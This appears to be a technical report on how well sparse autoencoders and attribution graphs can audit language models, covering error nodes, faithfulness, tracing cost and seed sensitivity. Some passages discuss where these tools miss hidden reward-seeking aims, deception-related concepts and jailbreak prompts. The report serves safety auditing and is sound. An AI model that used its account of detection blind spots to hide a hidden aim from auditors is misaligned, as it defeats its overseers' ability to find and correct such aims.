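| Layer | Loss with the SAE spliced in (bits) | Same top token as the original model | Bound with unlimited test data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 28 | 7.8 | 50% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.17 |

At layers 4 to 16, no amount of test data would bring the bound below 16.97. The reconstructions at those layers were worse, and later layers amplified the errors. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers, so this is not a general rule about early layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept only a fixed number of the strongest latents at every layer, regardless of the rule used to train the SAE, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

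Beating an even guess is a very low standard. Layer 20 meets it even though the spliced model's most likely next token there matches the original's only 36% of the time. The bound is also loose because it counts the damage done by the SAE twice, once in the spliced model's loss and again in G. An auditor who wanted to bound the original model's loss would do better to measure it directly, which gives 5.5 bits for the same 10,000 texts.

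Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept this, but point out that a direct bound provides no information about the SAE. They are right, though an auditor could get most of the benefit from G alone plus an allowance for sampling error, which at layer 30 would be 0.9 bits plus about 0.3. A third party could check this claim, but it concerns average prediction on English web text, and the framework explicitly leaves aside whether individual latents are labelled accurately.

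### Unexplained variance, missing concepts and safety

An SAE can easily miss a concept with almost no increase in unexplained variance. Suppose a model represents "this is a test" on one token in 100,000, and the feature accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens. An SAE that missed the feature entirely would lose one two-millionth of the total variance. If the omission raised the model's loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss would rise by 0.00005. An auditor would not notice the omission from either score.

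Conversely, an SAE can leave a lot of variance unexplained without missing a concept, because it may have the right directions but get the strength of each one wrong. A missing latent also doesn't always mean missing information. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. An auditor who searched for a single New York City latent would not find one, even though the reconstruction contained the information. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of relying on a latent because its label fits, when it may stay inactive on some of the cases it should cover, a problem known as feature absorption.

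Neither measure gives the share of safety-relevant computation that an SAE misses. The researchers could calculate that they had found 60% of London's boroughs because the full list is known, but nobody can do the same for the concepts a model might use to deceive its developers, because no such list exists. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, as an open problem.

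An auditor can get a more relevant answer by splicing the SAE into the model on the transcripts under investigation. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 20% of test runs. If the rate stays near 20% with the SAE spliced in, the reconstruction probably preserves most of what produces the behaviour. If the rate falls to zero while the model otherwise works normally, the SAE probably leaves out something the behaviour depends on. This test requires behaviour the auditor has already seen, so it cannot help to show that a model has no such tendency.

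## How an attribution graph is built and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder can show which latents are active while a model processes a prompt, but not how those latents influenced one another or the answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing method is meant to show those connections in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

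The first worked example in "Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the acronym. "DAG" is a single token, so one graph can cover the whole answer.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

Superposition makes an MLP's neurons hard to interpret, and SAEs describe the activations before and after an MLP but not the computation in between. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a sparse set of latents in place of the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

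Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ, y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP, and a_ℓ the latents that read from that layer. The encoder and decoder are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ · a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ · a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

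sparsity loss = λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of everything that latent i writes, joined into one long vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty, even if its activation grows further. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active latents.

The graphs are shorter when latents can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same piece of information at one layer after another, and separate transcoders, one per layer, need a new latent each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced that path with latents at layer 1.

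The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%.

### Replacing the MLP layers

The researchers then run the model with every MLP's output replaced by the CLT's. Attention works as usual in this "replacement model", but errors at one layer carry into later layers and can build up. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because the researchers kept only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

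The graphs therefore come from a corrected version, the "local replacement model", which the researchers build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the CLT's error at every layer and position. They also record the attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gives to each earlier position, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations. The local model adds the errors back as constants and holds the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same procedure and notes that the result can match the original model's activations exactly.

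The match is guaranteed, as it is for an SAE plus its own error, because at each layer the local model outputs ŷ + (y − ŷ), which equals y whatever the CLT predicted. So the match is not evidence that the CLT works the way the model does.

The local model can stop matching the original model as soon as the input changes. Suppose an MLP doubles its input and a transcoder always returns 5. For an input of 3, the MLP outputs 6, so the recorded error is 1, and adding it to the transcoder's output gives 6. If the input rises to 4, the MLP outputs 8 but the corrected transcoder still outputs 6. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which can differ from the curve elsewhere.

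### Edges in the DAG graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely output tokens, and an error node for each layer and position. With attention and normalisation frozen, every step from one latent to the input of the next is linear, so the researchers can state exactly how much each node contributes:

edge from s to t = a_s · w_s→t

Here a_s is the activation of the source latent, and w_s→t is the "virtual weight", the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of the source. It adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads:

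w_s→t = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ · e_t

In this formula, d_s,ℓ is the direction that the source s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target t reads. The matrix J_ℓ combines every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. Routes that pass through other latents appear in the graph as separate edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that software can compute all the edges into a target with a single backward pass.

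Suppose a latent for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say D_" latent, which promotes acronyms starting with D. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other edges into "say D_" are 0.6 from an "in an acronym" latent, −0.3 from a third latent and 0.7 from an error node, its total input is 3. The edges always add up to the total input, but here 0.7 of it comes from the error node, which nobody can label.

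In the real graph, the three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word promote latents for saying its first letter in the right position. These first-letter latents then promote a group of "say DAG" latents and the output token. Other latents represent being in the middle of an acronym that starts with N.

### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting table of edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

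B = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Keeping more of the behaviour makes the graph harder to read. For a prompt whose answer completes the acronym "IASG", the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, where completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for. Raising the score to 0.87 took 236 nodes.

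A person then labels the latents and combines similar ones into "supernodes". Three latents active on "Digital" responded to different spellings or contexts, but they could be combined because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method of grouping met all their needs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a way to automate part of this work. Human labels can also be wrong. In a graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a latent "the sum ends in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

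The simplified diagrams in publications leave out more than the pruned graphs do. The researchers omit parts they consider necessary but boring, and they deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour the diagram explains. An auditor who receives such a diagram should ask for the full graph's scores and remember that those scores do not apply to the diagram.

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They set the latents in one group to the opposite of their recorded values, hold attention fixed, and measure what happens to the other groups and to the output. Suppressing the "Digital" or "Analytics" group weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph.

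This is decent evidence that the groups matter for the answer, but the test is easy to pass. The direct effect of one group on the next is almost certain to agree with the graph, because the edge and the test use the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects on later groups could realistically disagree with it. The researchers also chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. When they suppressed the "say _A" group at the usual strength, the output hardly changed, and they had to push it to minus five times its recorded value to see a clear effect.

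### What disappears into error nodes

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an investigator who traces a path back to one has to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had set off the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. This should worry auditors, because people who try to get round a model's safeguards often write such prompts on purpose.

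Two scores measure how much influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, not influence that enters along the way from error nodes. If an answer depends on a chain of three steps and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each step, the completeness score is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

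The newest transcoders have improved these scores only a little. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs with about 1.2 million latents on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their design fixes the total number of active latents per token and lets training decide how to divide them among the layers. They compared it with Anthropic's JumpReLU approach and with a design that gives every layer the same number, and scored the graphs on 100 prompts:

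| Design | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number at every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best design, error nodes account for 38% of the influence on the output. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. Because a tool can score higher by using more latents, an auditor should check how many were active before comparing replacement scores.

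The averages also leave out large differences between layers. With the same number of latents at every layer, the CLT left over 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, and the new design reduced this by less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by only about 11%, so halving it would take roughly 76 times as many latents if the trend continued well beyond the sizes tested.

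A graph also leaves out latents that are inactive, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote "can't answer" responses, and other latents suppress them when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model made something up about an unknown person, an investigator may need to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work if the investigator already suspects what might be missing, but a CLT has millions of inactive latents on any prompt.

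### Why the model attended where it did

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then cannot explain the patterns themselves. It can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended to the first position. In the DAG graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

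Sometimes this leaves out everything of interest. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph had an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model repeated a word. When the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had copied the letter B, but not how it had identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

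Anthropic published a partial repair four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes for each pair of positions before it settles its attention pattern. The score depends on the activation at the position that is looking for information and on the activation at the position it might look at. If SAEs split the two activations into latents with directions f and strengths q and k, then, leaving out error and offset terms,

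score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i · k_j · (f_i · W_QK · f_j)

W_QK is one of the head's matrices. Each term in the sum corresponds to a pair of latents, one at each position, so a researcher can list the pairs that contributed most. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads seemed to attend to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from what these heads could detect at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to latents that mark a correct answer. Suppressing these latents on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. These interventions make the explanation considerably more convincing than the original graph.

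To make this repair work, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, because their other options built up so much error that error nodes dominated the graph. With SAEs, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the exact prompt and be harder to interpret. The method also explains the score at each position separately, although how much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores at the others. A researcher still has to look by hand for reasons why a head did not attend somewhere else.

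The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention nodes to graphs built from transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users of the website generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into interpretable parts and reports how much of each score is left over, which would give an auditor a measure of what the explanation misses.

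### Whether the graph shows the model's own mechanism

Even a graph with no error nodes could show a different route to the answer than the one the model took. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two routes "mechanistic faithfulness". Beyond their worked examples, they tested it on 20 prompts by removing each latent in the graph, one at a time, and measuring how the others changed in the original model. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly.

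Another test compared the effects of the same change on later layers of the local replacement model and the original model. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each layer. The direction of the effects in the local model became less accurate gradually, but their size could be badly wrong, perhaps because the local model freezes the normalisation.

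These results support using graphs to find promising mechanisms, which is how the researchers mostly use them, but they don't justify an auditor trusting a long chain of latents without testing it. A larger dictionary would not solve this problem, because the largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how training can give a transcoder a different mechanism from the network it is meant to copy. The network in the example is tiny and computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. A transcoder trained on random data learns the same method. When one particular input makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learns a latent that detects that input and outputs the answer directly, because using one latent instead of three better satisfies the sparsity penalty. This makes it look as if the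 network has memorised the input, when it has not. Penalising differences in how the transcoder and the network respond to small changes in their input largely fixed the problem, though Olah presents the work as preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in it.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also leave out intermediate steps of a computation, because a latent at an early layer can write directly to later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a hand-built network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The network makes the two comparisons at its first layer and combines them at its second. A CLT reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any latents at the second layer, so its graph showed a one-step lookup instead of the network's two-step computation.

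Nobody knows how often this happens in large models, where the true mechanism is usually unknown. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT activated more latents in the first layers than those layers' reconstruction error seemed to require, and fewer than one per token in the last layer. We would expect this pattern if early latents were replacing later ones, but it could also mean that the early latents were efficiently representing information that persists. The difference matters to an investigator who wants to know whether a model reasoned its way to an action or repeated a pattern it had memorised.

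### Replications on open models

Outside researchers now build these graphs for open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses an open-source library called circuit-tracer, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training CLTs and computing graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

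The computing needed to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) limits what outsiders can build. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a data-centre chip. The number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues said they did not train anything larger because of the computing required.

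Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports the most informative replication so far. It used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, because other researchers had already worked out part of how it performs one task. The Goodfire researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 latents on the model. With the CLT in place, the model reached 59% token accuracy, which they consider consistent with Anthropic's results. They then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be later than 11. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

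The graph included relevant latents, several of which respond to larger numbers in a sequence. But the latent with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted late years regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after a war that began in 1790. Another latent contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. The neurons from the earlier work followed the greater-than rule much more clearly.

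Goodfire does not know what caused the difference. The researchers measured each latent's effect separately, and several latents together might follow the rule better. They also chose the latents from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many. An auditor who saw only this graph would have identified latents that matter for the answer, but could easily have misjudged the rule the model uses to reach it.

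## How many prompts can be traced, and the human hours each takes

Goodfire's researchers traced one prompt, but an auditor would want to trace many. Whether that is practical depends on how often a graph explains anything and how long a person takes to read it.

### The case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks such as writing rhyming verse, adding numbers and refusing harmful requests. They estimate that the resulting graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. The share depends on what they found satisfying and which prompts they chose, so an auditor with different prompts could do much better or much worse.

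The published cases all come from the quarter of prompts that were traced successfully. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs, because each shows a mechanism operating in one context but doesn't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They labelled and grouped the latents before running the steering experiments, so they could not fit the labels to the results. This does not correct for how the cases were selected, and they describe the sample as "undoubtedly" biased by the limits of their tools.

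They also say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one case, other researchers had deliberately trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the latents for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to that answer, less than the latents for recipes in general. Yet suppressing the bias latents changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who followed only the strongest paths would have found an odd habit about recipes and could have missed the model's hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models.

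Graphs explain little when the answer depends on attention patterns, error nodes or inactive latents. It can also be unclear whether a graph has failed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", latents for that word were active before the second line began, and steering them changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such latents in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right latents, or the model may not have planned.

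### Two hours per prompt

According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. In its short account of the research, Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite about two hours per prompt for an experienced tracer.

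These figures are less independent than they look, because Birardi and Paulo took theirs from a panel discussion whose speakers included Lindsey and Ameisen, who helped develop the method. All the figures are rough estimates, and a newly trained auditor would presumably take longer.

Tracing 10,000 short prompts at two hours each would take an auditor 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. If one attempt in four succeeds and failures take as long as successes, the auditor ends up with 2,500 useful graphs, each of which takes eight hours on average. This is only an illustration, because it combines a success rate from one model with a time estimate for tracing in general. It also leaves out the time needed to test hypotheses drawn from the graphs.

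The auditor would learn rather little if none of those graphs showed a problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that there is "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. For example, suppose the auditor starts with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that tracing would expose the danger in a quarter of dangerous models. Finding nothing would then lower the chance to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%.

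### Why a graph covers one prompt and one token

A graph's edges depend on activations and attention patterns, which change with the prompt, so a graph for Dallas and Austin does not show how the model would handle Oakland and Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace the Oakland prompt separately. They then replaced the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt with California latents from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

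The calculation also starts from the score of a particular output token and works backwards. The "rabbit" graph covers only the choice of "rabbit", so an investigator who wanted to explain "starving", earlier in the same line, would need another graph. At two hours per token, tracing every token of a 300-token answer would take 600 hours. An auditor can avoid most of this work if a single token contains the answer, such as the "B" in a multiple-choice response, but a long argument or a series of actions by an agent may have no such token.

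One way to generalise is to trace more prompts and look for latents and connections that recur. Lindsey and colleagues say this gives only a lower bound on how widely a mechanism applies, because a dictionary may split one concept among several latents. Two prompts could use the same mechanism even if their graphs share few latents.

Another way is to study the virtual weights directly, without prompts. For connections that run through the residual stream alone, these weights depend only on the directions that latents write and read, so they are the same for every prompt. Researchers call them global weights. Superposition can make these weights misleading. In the triangle of French, code and law, the directions for French and code have a dot product of −0.5. A latent that writes along the French direction therefore has a virtual weight of −0.5 to a later latent that reads along the code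 direction, even if the model doesn't use French to detect code.

This interference does little harm in a single graph, because the graph includes only latents that are active on the prompt. A table of global weights includes connections between latents whether or not they are active together. A transcoder with 30 million latents, like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has up to 450 trillion connections between earlier and later latents, and it is impossible to tell from the weights alone which are useful and which are accidental.

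Researchers can reduce the interference by favouring latents that are active together across a large set of texts:

adjusted weight from s to t = w_s→t · (average of a_s · a_t) / (average of a_t)

This adjustment can make a rare but real connection look unimportant to an auditor. Suppose a real connection has a weight of 2, and its source has an activation of 4 but is active on only one in a thousand of the tokens where the target is active. If the target is equally strong each time, the adjusted weight is 2 × 4 × 0.001 = 0.008. An accidental connection with a weight of −0.5, whose source has an activation of 1 on one in ten of those tokens, gets −0.05, so it looks about six times as important. If a model behaves badly only in rare circumstances, the connections responsible could easily end up near the bottom of the list.

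### Automating the labels

Since global weights don't remove the need for individual graphs, researchers have tried to make each graph faster to read. The slow part is working out what the latents mean and grouping them into supernodes.

Probe prompting uses a few extra prompts to label and group latents. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes four or five variations, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software measures how each latent responds to them, applies fixed rules to assign it a role and a name, and merges latents that share both. It labelled one latent "Say (capital)" because, across the variations, the latent was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". In the original prompt the latent was active on "is", which might have suggested that it detects that word. The process takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single graphics chip, not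 counting tests of the labels.

On the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo's software put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated version scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 latents. Both scores count every ungrouped latent as an error, so grouping more latents raises them. They also don't depend on the labels, so shuffling the same 458 latents among the eight groups would not change them.

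The steering tests are more informative. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one entity, amplified the groups for another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as starting points, the answer changed to Austin in 40 cases. It did so in 38 cases when they used human labels for the Dallas groups, and never with random latents. They then ran the test on four kinds of question, all on the small open model Gemma-2-2B:

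| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a work | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels clearly pick out latents that matter. However, the success rates are higher than someone who had to choose the settings in advance would get, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap, searched for a better steering strength when the default failed, and counted the best result. They also made several attempts with the random latents, so the comparison is fair. All four kinds of question require the same two-step recall of facts. Birardi and Paulo have not tested the method on code, dialogue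 or longer reasoning, and they found that its rules for English function words did not transfer cleanly to French.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They have GPT-5 mini describe each latent from five passages of text, then sort the descriptions into named groups. This costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one of about 585.

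They compared the automatic groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten latents belonged to that group. It was right 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method, which had sorted the latents by the same kind of description that the judge read. In a second test, the judge had to pick out passages of text that activate the group's latents, and both methods scored about 82%.

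Patel and colleagues' method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made it more likely. These are good results, but the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for. On arithmetic, where earlier work had also established much of the mechanism, the labels were too coarse to capture it. The method ignores each latent's layer and position, as well as the edges between latents, all of which a human tracer would use.

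An auditor would more often have to search without knowing the answer. Patel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and the researchers read the ten it selected and found two interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and latents for rivers were active although the prompt did not mention water. The model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had planned ahead.

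The filter saves a lot of labour, since reading all 1,000 graphs by hand would take about 2,000 hours. But the researchers did not review the 990 graphs it rejected, so two in 1,000 is not a success rate. An auditor would need to know how many of those 990 were important, and could estimate this by reading a random sample of them.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the process from graph to description. They group a model's neurons by what influences them and what they influence, which avoids the need for a transcoder. A language model then describes each group, and a simulator scores the description. This method recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. They also studied a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful advice, which is much closer to an auditor's concerns than a question about state capitals. They found groups of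 neurons responsible for the jailbreak and could steer the model with them.

### Long reasoning and agents

None of these results updates the one-quarter figure from March 2025. The tests with high success rates used models much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and questions whose mechanism researchers already understood. The Wikipedia search did not measure a success rate. The prompts were also short. Anthropic said that scaling to the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of thought would require improving the method, and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results.

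Some researchers study long reasoning in units larger than latents. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for studying it sentence by sentence, because each token depends on all the ones before it. One of their methods estimates a sentence's importance by running the reasoning many times and comparing the final answers, which requires no access to activations. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through the generated text. Its graphs connect pieces of text and contain no latents, so an auditor who receives an "attribution graph" should check whether it is built from text or latents.

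Both approaches could help an investigator find the few points in a long transcript that seem to determine a decision. The investigator could then spend the two hours on a graph of latents for a token at one of those points, if the tracing software can handle all the text before it.

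## How results change with random seeds, dictionary size and other method choices

Training an SAE or tracing a circuit involves choices that have nothing to do with the model under audit, such as the random seed, the dictionary size and the limit on how many latents may be active at once. If other reasonable choices could have led to a different finding, the original finding is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. Researchers have measured this effect by changing one choice at a time.

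### Random seeds

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had about 33,000 latents and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their seeds differed.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers had to pair them up before comparing the two dictionaries. They looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

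Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The mismatch matters more because many of the unshared latents had labels that accurately predicted where they would be active. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. An auditor who trained only the second SAE would probably have had no latent for those citations.

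Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of latents that appear in just one of them. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggests this share levels off well above zero, although nine SAEs are few to extrapolate from.

These percentages also depend on other choices. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for the older ReLU design than for TopK, which keeps the k latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design.

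Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a model's activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model truly uses. An auditor can still use an SAE to show that something is present in the model. If a latent leads the auditor to a direction, and suppressing that direction changes the model's behaviour, the result holds whichever seed produced the latent. But finding no latent for deception is weak evidence that it is absent, because an SAE trained with another seed might have had one.

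Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, started from the same seed. When two of these SAEs agree, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### Dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small SAE dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones contain latents that can be divided further. Neither meets their definition of a canonical set of units, which must be unique, complete and indivisible. These results count against some researchers' hope that a large enough SAE would find the right set of features whatever the seed.

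One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert latents from a larger SAE and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the added latents carry information the smaller SAE was missing, and rises if they duplicate information it already represents. On GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half its size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

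The sparsity penalty causes a different problem in large dictionaries. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A small SAE might have one latent for each. A blue square then activates two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. Its "blue square" latent alone rebuilds the same activation at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the nine combinations even though the model has only six features. An auditor who searched the larger dictionary would not find a latent for "blue" alone.

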